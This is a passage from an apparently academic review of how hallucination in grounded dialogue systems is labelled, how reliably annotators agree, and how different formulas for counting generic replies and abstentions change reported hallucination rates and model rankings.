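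VISTA is similar to this proposal. A developer can give it background facts about the system, such as the identity of a virtual museum guide, although Lewis and colleagues had none for their tests. It also stores personal claims from earlier turns so that later ones can be compared with them. That comparison also requires the conversation itself. In an example from Lewis and colleagues, one claim places the assistant's brother in the city and another places him outside it, but they contradict each other only if both refer to the same brother. In a separate test on conversations in which a speaker contradicts an earlier turn, adding the full conversation to the prompts raised GPT-5's F1 from 24.9 to 86.1.

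### Supported replies that miss the question

In an example from the 2021 version of BEGIN, a user says they love eating at Starbucks and asks whether the system has been there. The system replies that the original Starbucks is in Seattle and dates from 1971. Dziri and colleagues call such replies uncooperative. The term comes from the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of conversation, under which speakers try to be relevant and helpful.

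CTRL had the lowest hallucination rate of the three models in the audit, but 42.0% of its replies were uncooperative. That is 68% of its supported replies, compared with 26% for people and 24% for GPT-2. Only 19.5% of CTRL's replies were both supported and cooperative, compared with 24.1% of people's replies.

Most of the uncooperative replies copied large parts of the source, and some copied all of it. Dziri and colleagues attribute this to CTRL's training, which rewarded overlap with the source. Every sentence follows from itself, so a program that ignored the user and always pasted the source sentence would have a support rate of 100%.

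Low hallucination rates for models of this kind therefore call for caution. In the AIS study, evaluators judged 92.4% of the interpretable replies from the controlled T5, which used similar tags, to be attributable. But they ignored relevance, so some of those replies may have had the same fault. How well a reply fits the conversation is also a matter of degree. When asked what it thought of cinematography, CTRL began "You're right" and repeated nearly the whole source definition. The annotators labelled that reply as entailment, although stricter annotators could have called it uncooperative.

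One approach is to treat poor fit as a kind of hallucination. *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses dialogues from DiaHalu, a collection whose hallucination categories include incoherence and irrelevance. If the audit had counted uncooperative replies this way, CTRL's rate would have been 78.0% and GPT-2's 84.8%. The two models would look almost equally bad, although GPT-2 mostly invents content and CTRL mostly copies.

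Annotators can record that difference by answering separate questions about each reply. In *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025), annotators who build conversations check each reply for faithfulness, completeness, style and appropriateness. The Starbucks reply would pass the faithfulness check but fail the appropriateness check. *NC-Bench* (2026) focuses on conversational fit more than faithfulness, and this includes whether a model recognises that a document can't answer the user's question.

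In the audit, annotators judged whether a reply was cooperative only if they had first judged it faithful. The results therefore can't show how often GPT-2's invented replies also missed the question. Judging cooperation for every reply would fill that gap, but would require one more judgement for each reply not judged faithful.

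## Annotators, agreement and wrong labels

Every extra label or question gives annotators another chance to disagree. Researchers try to limit disagreement with training and checks, and they publish agreement figures as evidence that these measures worked.

### Running a labelling round

Rashkin and colleagues document their procedure unusually well. Their nine full-time raters in Hyderabad were native speakers of Indian English with no background in linguistics. The raters began with a pilot of 50 to 100 items and wrote down a reason for every rating. The researchers read these reasons to find common misunderstandings, gave feedback and revised the instructions. During the main round, the raters collected cases they found hard to judge. The researchers ruled on these and added recurring types to the guidelines. A project lead on the raters' team checked samples of the finished work.

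Raters became much faster with practice. A conversational item took 375 seconds on average in the pilot. In the main round, where raters no longer had to write reasons, the average fell from 137 seconds at the start to 73 at the end. Five raters judged each reply, so even at the final speed, each reply took about six minutes of work in total.

For the 2022 version of BEGIN, Dziri and colleagues ran two pilot batches of about 100 replies, graded the answers by hand and explained the mistakes. They then checked quality after every 3,000 annotations. Their audit of human conversations needed stricter entry rules because it used online crowdworkers. The team gave them a 14-question test, then a pilot of about 50 tasks, and removed workers who did badly. In the main round, the team inspected answers daily, rejected poor work and blocked repeat offenders. Only four workers labelled the roughly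 4,000 replies. This selection makes the labels consistent, but the whole dataset depends on how four people read the rules.

Software can catch some annotation mistakes. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025), annotators labelling machine-written summaries recorded intermediate decisions, such as whether a sentence contains a fact and whether the document supports it. The software rejected any final label inconsistent with those decisions. A second annotator then reviewed each label.

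Most studies also collect several votes per reply and take the majority. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, measured how much a second opinion helps. Their 18 trained annotators judged answers based on documents, some of them very long. A single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two who agreed were right 89% of the time. If annotators made their mistakes independently and had two labels to choose from, two who agreed would be right more often:

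0.77² / (0.77² + 0.23²) = 0.92

With the four labels in this study, the figure should be even higher, because two annotators who are both wrong may choose different wrong labels. The shortfall suggests that annotators tend to make the same mistakes on the same sentences, and extra votes do little to correct such mistakes.

For the first third of the data, Chen and colleagues started with two annotators per sentence, added two more if the first two disagreed, and another two if there was still no clear majority. This assigns more annotators to difficult sentences, but if the first two make the same mistake, no one else checks the sentence. For the rest of the data, they used a statistical model of each annotator's reliability to remove the least reliable ones, and collected three votes per sentence.

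### When all three raters differ

Three raters choosing among three labels can each pick a different one. Given the passage about New York's five boroughs and the reply "The city has a long and rich history", one rater might accept the merger of 1898 as support, another might call the reply unsupported, and a third might call it generic. Dziri and colleagues excluded replies like this from BEGIN in 2022 because they had no majority label.

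BEGIN excludes replies on which no two of the three annotators agreed. This is understandable, since a detector can't be scored without a correct answer, but it removes the replies that divide people most, which a detector in a working product also has to handle. Scores on BEGIN are therefore probably higher than they would be on an unfiltered set.

Replies with a two-to-one vote stay in the data and count as much as unanimous ones. The yes-or-no questions in AIS avoid most ties because five people answer them, but a majority label from a three-to-two vote hides similar doubt. Rashkin and colleagues suggest that later users of the method separate unanimous cases from split ones, which is only possible if researchers keep the individual votes.

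### Comparing agreement between studies

The main dialogue studies report the following figures.

| Study | What annotators chose between | Annotators | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEGIN, 2021 | Ratings on several questions | Raters | Alpha about 0.41, averaged over the questions |
| BEGIN, 2022 | Three labels | Trained raters | Alpha 0.7 |
| AIS, Wizard of Wikipedia | Supported or not | Trained full-time raters | Alpha 0.79 |
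| 2022 audit, Wizard of Wikipedia | Five labels | Two linguistics students | Kappa 0.89 |
| 2022 audit, Wizard of Wikipedia | Five labels | Selected crowdworkers | Kappa 0.75 |

In the first three rows, the figures rise as the number of choices falls, but the audit's linguists reached the highest figure with five labels. They did almost as well on the other two collections, with a kappa of 0.85 on CMU-DoG and 0.83 on TopicalChat. The rows also differ in many other ways. The audit's annotators judged human replies, while BEGIN's judged machine-written ones. AIS raters had already set aside replies they could not understand. The 0.41 measures agreement on the 2021 raters' answers to rating questions, not on labels.

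Agreement can also vary when the task stays the same. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, annotators judged 300 answers to questions from three collections. Kappa was 0.69 on one collection and 0.83 on another. This gap is larger than the one between BEGIN (0.7) and AIS (0.79), but it may still be partly chance, because each collection supplied only about 100 answers and the margins of error overlapped.

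The coefficients also depend on how common each label is. In the AIS study of Wizard of Wikipedia, pairs of raters agreed 93% of the time on whether a reply was understandable and 88% of the time on whether it was supported. Yet alpha was only 0.60 for the first question and 0.79 for the second. Nearly all the replies were understandable, so raters would often have agreed on the first question by chance.

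*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) provides an extreme example from another task. Two annotators checked 400 test questions for ambiguity and agreed on 393, but kappa was only 0.453 because so few questions were ambiguous that expected chance agreement was about 97%. Anyone who publishes a coefficient should therefore also publish the raw agreement and the share of each label.

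### Coarse and fine labels on the same replies

The 2021 version of BEGIN gives a cleaner comparison because Dziri and colleagues estimated agreement for two sets of labels on the same replies. Individual raters matched the majority about 90% of the time with three labels and 75% with five. The three labels were those of natural language inference, so hallucinated, off-topic and generic replies all counted as neutral. They differ from the labels adopted in 2022.

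The 75% is weaker than it looks, because each rater's own vote helps to form the majority. When two of three raters outvote the third, two-thirds of the votes match by definition. If every reply had a majority and the raters were unanimous on a share u of them, the matching rate would be

u + (1 − u) × 2/3 = 2/3 + u/3

A rate of 90% then means the raters were unanimous on about 70% of the replies, and a rate of 75% means they were unanimous on only about 25%.

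Merging labels cannot lower raw agreement, because two raters who chose the same one of the five labels still agree afterwards. But the size of the increase implies that much of the disagreement in 2021 was about which kind of neutral reply the raters were looking at. This fits the difficulty Dziri and colleagues later had separating hallucinated from off-topic replies.

Annotators also agreed less on more detailed judgements in *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 693 records of AI agents working through multi-step tasks. Before discussing their differences, they agreed on whether the agent had hallucinated in 98.9% of records, on the category of error in 81.9% and on the step responsible in 77.9%. The first judgement was easy because annotators could compare the agent's final answer with the correct one. For the other two, they had to trace an error back through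 the record. Seeing explanations drafted by language models probably raised their agreement, while the earlier removal of records on which four language models fully agreed probably lowered it.

### Agreement with experts

Raters can agree with each other and still be wrong. To check for this, Rashkin and colleagues had two experts from the research team label 50 QReCC replies, first separately and then together until they reached a consensus. For judgments of whether a reply was supported, alpha was 0.76 among the raters but 0.54 between the raters and the experts, and raw agreement was 89% and 78% respectively. The experts tended to be stricter than the raters.

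The raters' project lead had sampled about 4% of the conversational judgements and found 99% of the sample acceptable. Such a check can confirm that raters apply the rules as their team understands them, but the team may understand the rules differently from the people who wrote them. The experts did not label any Wizard of Wikipedia replies, so the raters' labels for that collection, which had an alpha of 0.79, cannot be compared with expert labels.

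Most of the disagreements on support were about names. In one example, a user asks about a charity that John Mayer works for, and the system replies that John Mayer created the "Back to You" fund. The passage describes the fund in a section about someone it calls "mayer". The raters accepted the reply, but the experts rejected it because the passage might be about a different Mayer. But the passage also says that the foundation auctions "exclusive john mayer items", from which most readers would conclude that it is the same Mayer. The experts seem too strict here, so a low alpha between raters and experts does not prove that the raters were wrong.

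Nor are crowdworkers always the lenient group. In the 2022 audit, they found more hallucination in human replies than the linguists did.

Training probably matters more than whether someone is a crowdworker. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, recruited workers with minimal qualifications to judge 400 texts from four of the datasets in *TRUE*, the collection with two-way labels. Even after they discarded clearly invalid work, Fleiss' kappa was only 0.074, barely above chance. The tested and closely supervised workers in the audit reached 0.75. The texts and labels differed, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

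Two of the researchers acted as experts and labelled 222 texts on which language models had disagreed with the original label. Their kappa was 0.486 when they worked alone and 0.851 after they discussed their differences, as the number of texts they disagreed on fell from about 54 to about 15. Much of the disagreement on these difficult texts therefore came from things that discussion could resolve, such as an overlooked detail. But the kappa after discussion does not measure independent judgement, because one expert may have given way to the other.

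### Wrong labels in the benchmarks

For *TRUE*, the researchers checked texts by hand and counted how many had the wrong label. The texts came from summarization, fact-checking and paraphrasing as well as dialogue.

| Texts examined | Wrong labels |
|---|---|
| Misjudged by all three of the best detectors | 35 of 80 |
| Misjudged by one or two of them | 27 of 100 |
| Chosen at random | 10 of 100 |

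*TRUE* concludes that wrong labels are typical of hard texts and not a general problem. But if detectors are reasonably good, we would expect some concentration of wrong labels among the texts they appear to get wrong. Suppose a detector is wrong on 10% of texts, and the labels are independently wrong on 10%. The detector and the label then disagree on 18% of texts, and the label is wrong in half of those cases. Anyone who studies a detector's apparent errors should therefore check the labels first.

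The 10% figure may not apply to dialogue. Only 836 of the roughly 105,000 texts in *TRUE* come from BEGIN. If the researchers drew their random sample evenly from all the texts, it probably included about one BEGIN reply.

Nahum and colleagues found wrong labels on 21.2% of 160 replies from the 2021 version of BEGIN, and they estimate that at least 15.8% of the whole set is mislabelled. By comparison, they found 8.1% in VitaminC, the fact-checking collection that makes up most of *TRUE*. In one BEGIN example, the source identifies Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the reply is "She is the nominee in 2016." The experts changed the label from "inconsistent" to "consistent".

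If 21.2% of the original labels are wrong, a perfect detector would agree with them only about 79% of the time. The true error rate could be higher, because the experts reviewed only replies where language models' labels differed from the original ones, so they would have missed any errors the models also made. It could also be lower, because unsupported opinions count as hallucination in BEGIN, while the definition in *TRUE* does not require a source to support opinions. An expert who followed that definition might have changed a label that was right under BEGIN's rules.

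Correcting the labels also changed the ranking of nine detectors on the four datasets combined. GPT-4 rose from third place to first, and its ROC AUC increased from 0.81 to 0.93. DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model trained on the uncorrected labels, fell from second to eighth. GPT-4's rise is partly a product of the method, because a label could change only if it differed from the prediction of a group of models that included GPT-4. Corrections were therefore likely to favour GPT-4's answers. DeBERTa-v3 may have fallen because it had learned the annotators' mistakes along with the task.

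Newer datasets have wrong labels too. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* mentions some in FaithBench, the collection of summaries with benign and questionable additions. It also suggests that disagreement among FaithBench's annotators partly explains why the best automatic judge did not exceed 84%.

### Keeping disagreement as data

Taking a majority vote means treating the minority labels as mistakes. Ding and colleagues argue that annotators often differ for good reasons, and they criticise AIS for assuming a "generic hearer" when real annotators differ in culture and expertise. They give separate labels to two common causes of disagreement in summaries.

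The first is unclear rules about outside knowledge. According to one document, the golfer Jack Nicklaus got his first green jacket in 1963, at a record young age, and had six by 1986. The summary credits him with six wins at the Masters Tournament. Someone who follows golf knows that the winner receives a green jacket and would call the summary supported, but someone else might not. Ding and colleagues label the sentence "Out-Dependent", meaning that the document D does not entail the sentence s by itself, but does so together with knowledge of the world, E:

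D ⊭ s and (E ∪ D) ⊨ s

The second cause is a sentence with two readings. One summary, for example, describes a factory that was "relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The document supports the sentence if 2007 is the year of the protests, but not if it is the year of the move. Ding and colleagues label such sentences "Ambiguous" and record the label that each reading would receive.

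About 9% of the sentences in their collection were Out-Dependent, so the rule about outside knowledge can noticeably change a hallucination rate. But the definition is too broad for grounded dialogue. A reply that a free ferry runs between Staten Island and Manhattan would be Out-Dependent even if the source never mentions ferries, because world knowledge alone entails it. The label therefore covers both inferences that need a little background and true facts that a system added from memory. Annotators also have to check whether the added fact is true, and in this study they searched the web to do so.

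Other researchers ask only whether a text is clear enough to judge. For *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025), professional linguists looked for ambiguities in summary sentences that would affect the verdict, and two experts made the final decision. Kappa for whether a sentence was ambiguous was about 0.73 in the finished data, so people can recognise ambiguity fairly consistently, at least with this much review. *Averaging Bias* (2026), which studies whether labels for whole summaries hold for each sentence, let its annotator choose "Unclear/fragment" as well as faithful or unfaithful.

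To study how annotators' mistakes affect test results, Chen and colleagues replaced 15% of their final labels with labels that dissenting annotators had given, then tested detectors against the altered set. The measured accuracy of a language model acting as judge fell from 74.9% to 70.7%. When they flipped 15% of the labels at random instead, it fell to 66.4%. Chen and colleagues suspect that people disagree mostly about difficult answers, which the detector often gets wrong anyway, so some of the altered labels match its mistakes. Random flips also affect easy answers, which it would otherwise get right. Researchers who imitate human error with random flips may therefore overestimate how much that error lowers a detector's score.

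## Turning labels into a hallucination rate

Most readers of an evaluation see only the hallucination rate, not the labels behind it. Researchers calculate the rate by dividing the number of hallucinated replies by a total, and they have to decide how to count generic replies. Even with the same labels, that decision can change the rate by more than ten percentage points.

### Three formulas

Let H be the number of hallucinated replies, G the number of generic ones and S the number of supported ones. In the figures below, H includes partial hallucinations and S includes uncooperative replies.

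| What to do with generic replies | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Keep them as a class of their own | H / (H + G + S) |
| Count them as unsupported | (H + G) / (H + G + S) |
| Leave them out | H / (H + S) |

Suppose a system answers every message with "That's nice". Its hallucination rate is 0% if generic replies have their own class and 100% if they count as unsupported. If they are left out of the calculation, the rate is undefined because the denominator, H + S, is zero.

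The hallucination rate is the same whether generic replies get their own class or count as supported, because either way they are in the denominator and not the numerator. A separate class therefore helps readers spot an evasive system only if researchers publish the size of that class with the rate. Leaving generic replies out of the calculation amounts to assuming they would split between hallucinated and supported in the same proportion as the other replies.

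Let h, g and s be the shares of hallucinated, generic and supported replies. The rate with generic replies as a separate class is h, which is never higher than h/(1 − g), the rate with generic replies left out. Counting generic replies as unsupported gives h + g, which is at least as high as both because it exceeds h/(1 − g) by gs/(1 − g), and that is never negative. The three rates are close together when generic replies are rare, so the choice of formula matters most when one system gives many more generic replies than another.

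### A tie that becomes a ten-point gap

The 2022 audit by Dziri and colleagues contains such a pair. On CMU-DoG, the collection of conversations about films, people gave generic replies far more often than CTRL, the version of GPT-2 with control tags, did. The same is true on TopicalChat. The last three columns give the hallucination rate under each formula.

| Replies | Generic | Supported | Own class | Count as unsupported | Leave out |
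|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-DoG, people | 13.2% | 20.3% | 66.5% | 79.7% | 76.6% |
| CMU-DoG, CTRL | 2.5% | 30.5% | 67.0% | 69.5% | 68.7% |
| TopicalChat, people | 12.7% | 23.4% | 63.9% | 76.6% | 73.2% |
| TopicalChat, CTRL | 2.0% | 32.8% | 65.2% | 67.2% | 66.5% |

When generic replies are a separate class, people and CTRL are nearly tied on both datasets. If generic replies count as unsupported, CTRL is ahead by 10.2 points on CMU-DoG and 9.4 on TopicalChat.

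The audit doesn't report the models' generic shares, so CTRL's are calculated here as 100% minus the shares of the other classes. For the human replies, the same calculation matches the generic shares that Dziri and colleagues later published in *FAITHDIAL*.

The samples are also small. For a share p in a sample of n replies, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.665 and n = 200, the standard error is about 3.3 points, and the standard error of the difference between two such samples is about 4.7 points. The half-point difference on CMU-DoG amounts to one reply in 200, so it is not evidence of a real difference. The ten-point difference has a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 19 points, so it is probably real but could be small. Without generic replies, the difference is 7.9 points and its 95% interval just includes zero.

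This affects one of the audit's conclusions. Dziri and colleagues write that the models hallucinate even more than the people in the conversations they learned from, with CTRL on Wizard of Wikipedia as the only exception. For CTRL on the other two collections, that claim rests on differences of 0.5 and 1.3 percentage points, and it reverses under either of the other formulas. The claim holds for GPT-2, whose rate on CMU-DoG is 81.5%, 89.0% or 88.1% depending on the formula, always well above the human rate. The exception also holds under all three formulas, since CTRL's rate on Wizard of Wikipedia is between 36.0% and 38.5%, and the human rate is between 62.0% and 67.3%.

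A lower hallucination rate for CTRL doesn't mean that its replies were better. When generic replies count as unsupported, the rate is 100% minus the supported share, so CTRL's ten-point lead on CMU-DoG consists of additional supported replies. On that dataset, 30.5% of CTRL's replies were supported, but this includes 17.0% that were uncooperative, which mostly copy the source and ignore the user. Only 13.5% of CTRL's replies were both supported and cooperative, compared with 16.2% of the human replies. On TopicalChat, the figures were 12.1% for CTRL and 22.9% for the human replies. All three formulas count both cooperative and uncooperative replies in S, so none of them captures this difference.

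### The case for two labels

Researchers who compare results across datasets face the same decision about generic replies, since few datasets use the same labels. *TRUE* converts the labels of its eleven datasets to two, consistent and inconsistent with the source, because most of the datasets don't have detailed error labels. *TRUE* also argues that two labels suit developers who use a detector to filter out bad replies, since each reply either passes or doesn't.

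Finally, *TRUE* argues that grounded generation was still at an early stage in 2022, when a shared simple standard would help more than detailed error labels. Detailed labels proved valuable in machine translation, but researchers introduced them only after years of progress had made coarse labels insufficient. This argument about timing has weakened the most, because systems have improved greatly since 2022 and collections such as RAGTruth now have more detailed labels. The arguments from comparison and filtering still hold.

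*TRUE* allows finer schemes but asks their creators to supply a rule for converting their labels to binary ones. This is a modest request, and such a rule would prevent later users from each inventing a different one. The conversions in *TRUE* itself show how much these rules can differ. The table covers six of its datasets.

| Dataset | A text is consistent if | Consistent |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval (summaries) | All three experts gave it 5 out of 5 for consistency | 81.6% |
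| FRANK (summaries) | A majority of annotators accepted every sentence | 33.2% |
| MNBM (summaries) | A majority of annotators found no hallucination | 10.2% |
| BEGIN, 2021 (dialogue) | Its label is entailment | 33.7% |
| DialFact (dialogue) | Its label is "supported"; personal replies are removed first | 38.5% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | It is a paraphrase of the source | 44.2% |

A summary that two experts rate 5 and a third rates 4 counts as inconsistent in SummEval, although a majority vote like MNBM's would probably have accepted it. The PAWS rule tests for paraphrase, which differs slightly from support, since a sentence that repeats half of its source is supported but isn't a paraphrase. *TRUE* acknowledges this and keeps PAWS because the non-paraphrases in it usually contradict the source.

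The DialFact percentage excludes small talk, while the BEGIN percentage includes it as inconsistent, so the two rates have different formulas.

### What the conversion did to BEGIN

The label frequencies that Dziri and colleagues published for BEGIN's 2021 development set show the size of the problem. Everything except entailment became inconsistent:

0.6% + 6.1% + 27.5% + 32.2% = 66.4%

These are contradictions, off-topic replies, generic replies and hallucinations, in that order. Generic replies make up 27.5 of the 66.4 points, or about 41% of the inconsistent class.

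The conversion rule conflicts with the definition in *TRUE*, which doesn't require a source to support chit-chat. The rule makes "That's nice" inconsistent, although it would be consistent under the definition.

If every generic reply had counted as consistent, the consistent share would have been 61.1% instead of 33.6%. That figure would probably have been too high, because 78% of the generic replies might contain hallucinated information. Counting only the other 22% as consistent would have raised the share to about 40%. The correct share under the definition lies between these two figures, but nobody can calculate it from the two converted labels.

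The formula also affects the apparent gap between the two versions of BEGIN. With generic replies in their own class, the hallucination rate is 31.2 points higher in the 2022 data than in the 2021 development set. If generic replies count as unsupported, the rates are 66.4% and 76.5%, a difference of 10.1 points. Neither difference is evidence of a trend, because the systems and datasets also changed.

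### Which conversions can be undone

After five labels are merged into two, no rule can recover the original five. A conversion is reversible only if each old label maps to a different new label, as when researchers rename "attributable" as "consistent".

Overall shares are easier to recover than the labels of individual replies. As long as some replies are hallucinated and some are supported, any two of the three rates are enough to calculate all three shares. Suppose a paper gives the human rate on CMU-DoG as 66.5% with generic replies in their own class and 76.6% with them left out. The generic share is then

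1 − 66.5/76.6 = 13.2%

and the remaining 20.3% are supported. A single rate isn't enough. If a paper gives only the 66.5%, the other replies could all be supported or all be generic, and the rate with generic replies counted as unsupported could be anything from 66.5% to 100%.

Missing labels can also cause problems when researchers train a detector on the data. For *FAITHDIAL*, Dziri and colleagues trained one on about 14,000 hallucinated replies and 20,000 faithful ones, then used it to calculate the percentage of unfaithful replies from each dialogue model. The training data included no generic replies, but the detector has only two outputs, so it classifies every generic reply from a model as either hallucinated or faithful. The resulting rate therefore doesn't clearly correspond to any of the three formulas.

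### The same choice in recent benchmarks

Newer benchmarks usually have to account for abstentions rather than small talk, but the arithmetic is the same. *KGHaluBench* (2026) tests what language models know about people, places and other entities, and classifies each response as aligned with a description of the entity, hallucinated or abstained. Two of the models tested had the same share of aligned responses. The abstained shares below are again what remains after subtracting the aligned and hallucinated shares from the total.

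| Model | Aligned | Abstained | Own class | Count as failures | Leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.8% | 31.2% | 30.0% | 61.2% | 43.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38.8% | 2.5% | 58.7% | 61.2% | 60.2% |

*KGHaluBench* uses the own-class formula for its headline hallucination rate, so Gemma's rate is almost twice Llama's. If abstentions counted as failures, the two models would tie. The headline formula favours models that decline often. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 49.4% of the questions, so its hallucination rate could not have exceeded 50.6% even if every answer it gave had been wrong.

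The formula can also reverse a ranking. In one test from *The FACTS Leaderboard*, models answer difficult questions using a search engine. Gemini 3 Pro answered 83.8% correctly and declined 4.4%, which leaves 11.8% wrong. Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 69.8% correctly and declined 22.2%, which leaves 8.0% wrong. Claude has the lower error rate if declined questions are counted as a separate class or left out of the total (10.3% against 12.4% when left out). If they count as failures, its rate is almost twice Gemini's, at 30.2% against 16.2%. The test measures factual errors, not whether a source supports the answer, but a grounded system that often declines would likewise benefit from a formula that doesn't count declining as failure.

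*Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) gives refusals the same label as hallucinations because it aims to find a correct response where one exists. To check that refusals didn't dominate the label, the researchers searched for phrases such as "don't know", "cannot" and "can't". They found few matches, and some were false hits, including an answer about the Puff Daddy song "Can't Hold Me Down". The merged label does little harm for that purpose, but it would do more in a test of models that refuse often.

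Li and colleagues instead leave abstentions out of their main score. Chen and colleagues label sentences and then merge the labels, counting "Contradicted" and "Not Mentioned" as unfaithful and "Supported" and "Supplementary" as faithful. They state this rule, so readers can change it. Their labels closely follow those of FACTS Grounding, which has a separate label for greetings and opinions, so "Supplementary" presumably covers similar sentences.

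### Other differences in the denominator

Two hallucination rates can treat refusals the same way but have different denominators. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory in AI health assistants, defines its rate as the share of incorrect responses in which the assistant gave an answer instead of refusing. Suppose one assistant gets 10 of 100 questions wrong, with nine invented answers and one refusal. Another gets 60 wrong, with 30 invented answers and 30 refusals. Their rates are 90% and 50%, so the first looks much worse even though it invented fewer answers. The measure is useful for learning what a system does when it fails, but a reader could easily mistake it for the share of all answers that are invented.

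The hallucination rate also depends on the unit being counted. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) studies AI-written code that refers to software packages that don't exist. It gives one rate for package references and another for whole responses, counting a response as hallucinated if it contains even one invented package. Refusals contain no references, so they don't affect the rate for references, but they lower the rate for responses. The share of refusals and responses without usable code ranged from 1.27% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 31.51% for GPT-5.4-mini at its lowest reasoning setting. If both models invented a package in 10% of their other responses, their rates for all responses would be 9.9% and 6.8%. The study publishes both rates along with the refusals, so readers can see when refusals may have lowered a model's rate.

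Researchers also change the denominator when they leave items out. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, convert six datasets to two labels and publish the full mapping. One of them, FAVABench, has 460 responses, of which 224 contradict known facts, 83 contain only other factual errors such as invented details, and 153 contain no factual errors. Their test of factual contradictions leaves out the 83. This is sensible for testing a detector, because a response with other factual errors is a poor example of a clean one. However, it raises the share of responses with contradictions from 48.7% in the original dataset to 59.4% in the test. Counting every type of factual error gives 66.7% of the original responses. All three percentages are correct, but a careless reader could quote any of them as the hallucination rate.

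Chen and colleagues selected items earlier in the process, keeping questions on which one model's answer shared very few words with the reference answer. They hoped to find more hallucinations for the same annotation effort. About 35% of the 3,224 items in their dataset are hallucinated. Given this selection, the models' hallucination rates on ordinary questions could well be lower.

### What to publish with a rate

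A reader can recalculate a rate under another formula if the report includes the label counts, the conversion rule, the denominator and an interval. The entry for CTRL on CMU-DoG would look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Label counts | 125 hallucinated, 9 partly hallucinated, 5 generic, 27 supported and cooperative, 34 supported but uncooperative |
| Conversion rule | Partly hallucinated counts as hallucinated; uncooperative counts as supported; generic is a class of its own |
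| Denominator | All 200 labelled replies, with none excluded |
| Rate | 134/200 = 67.0%, 95% interval 60.2% to 73.1% |

These counts come from multiplying the published percentages by 200. This doesn't work for the human replies, because 61.4% of 200 is 122.8, which is not a whole number. The human percentages fit a total of 197, with 121 hallucinated, 10 partly hallucinated, 26 generic, 32 supported and cooperative, and 8 uncooperative, so three replies seem to be missing. This hardly changes the rates, but the denominator should have been stated.

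The denominator should also account for replies excluded earlier, such as those without a majority label in BEGIN and those flagged in the AIS study. If the excluded replies are mostly vague or confusing, the rate is calculated on an easier set than the one the system produced.

For the interval, the Wilson method is a good default, and *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* uses it for both of its rates. With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are

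(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a rate near 50%, the Wilson interval is almost the same as the rate plus or minus two standard errors. The difference matters for rare labels. If a system produces no hallucinations in 200 replies, the simpler method gives an interval of zero width, as though the system could never hallucinate, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 1.9%.

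Neither method accounts for labelling errors, and both assume that replies are independent. Replies from the same conversation often share a source and a topic, so the true uncertainty can be larger. The choice of formula matters even when the interval is narrow. The FACTS Grounding scores that Jacovi and colleagues published have margins of only 1.7 to 2.3 points, but Gemini 1.5 Flash lost first place when evasive responses counted as inaccurate. Its score fell by 2.9 points, and it finished 0.7 points behind the new leader. That gap is less than half the margin on either model's score, so the drop is better evidence of evasive responses than the change in rank.

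## Testing metrics and classifiers against the labels

The founding studies tested four kinds of automatic detectors against human labels: word overlap, embedding similarity, NLI classifiers, and methods that generate and answer questions.

### Overlap, embeddings and NLI

The simplest detector counts the words that a reply and its source have in common. If they share m words, and the reply has |r| words and the source |K|, the overlap score is

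F1 = 2m / (|r| + |K|)

In an example from Honovich and colleagues, the source describes coffee as slightly acidic, and a system replied that "coffee is very acidic". Compared with only the words "coffee is slightly acidic", the reply shares three of its four words and has a word-overlap F1 score of 0.75. A correct paraphrase, "Coffee has a little acid in it", shares only one word and scores 0.18. BLEU and ROUGE, which come from machine translation and summarization, can also score a wrong reply above a correct one, though they can count longer matching sequences as well as single words.

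Embedding methods compare the meanings of words instead of their spellings. BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word into a vector that depends on its context. The version that *TRUE* tests matches each word of the reply to the closest word in the source, then averages the similarities. This penalizes paraphrases less. But "very" and "slightly" appear in similar contexts, so their vectors are probably close, and the error about coffee may hardly lower the score.

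An NLI classifier's score is the probability that the source entails the reply. The classifier can in principle learn that "slightly" does not entail "very". But it judges the whole reply, including parts that nobody needs to check. *With a Little Push, NLI Models can Robustly and Efficiently Predict Faithfulness* (Steen, Opitz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a speaker who loves American pancakes and adds, correctly, that they are like Scotch pancakes. Human annotators labelled the reply as supported, but the source does not entail that the speaker loves pancakes.

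### Q², step by step

Q², the question-based measure of Honovich and colleagues, checks a reply piece by piece. In the full reply "coffee is very acidic. it has stimulating effects on humans.", the source supports the second sentence.

1. A program marks the names and noun phrases in the reply, such as "coffee".
2. For each phrase, a model writes questions that the phrase should answer. For "coffee", it wrote "What is very acidic?"
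3. A second model answers each question from the reply. If the answer differs from the original phrase, Q² discards the question. It also discards most questions about the speaker.
4. The second model answers the remaining questions from the source, or reports that the source has no answer. The source calls nothing very acidic, so this question has no answer.
5. Q² compares the two answers. Identical answers score 1, and a missing answer scores 0. For other pairs, an NLI model decides whether the source's answer entails the reply's, so "Los Angeles" can match "LA". Entailment scores 1 and contradiction 0, while a neutral pair gets its word-overlap score.
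6. The reply's score is the average over all its questions.

The question about acidity scores 0. Suppose the second sentence produces two more questions and both score 1. The reply then averages 0.67, above the threshold of 0.5 that Honovich and colleagues used to illustrate the method, so it passes despite the error. Averaging is more lenient than the AIS rule that one unsupported detail makes the whole reply fail. *TRUE* suggests taking the lowest score instead, but this would also reject more supported replies.

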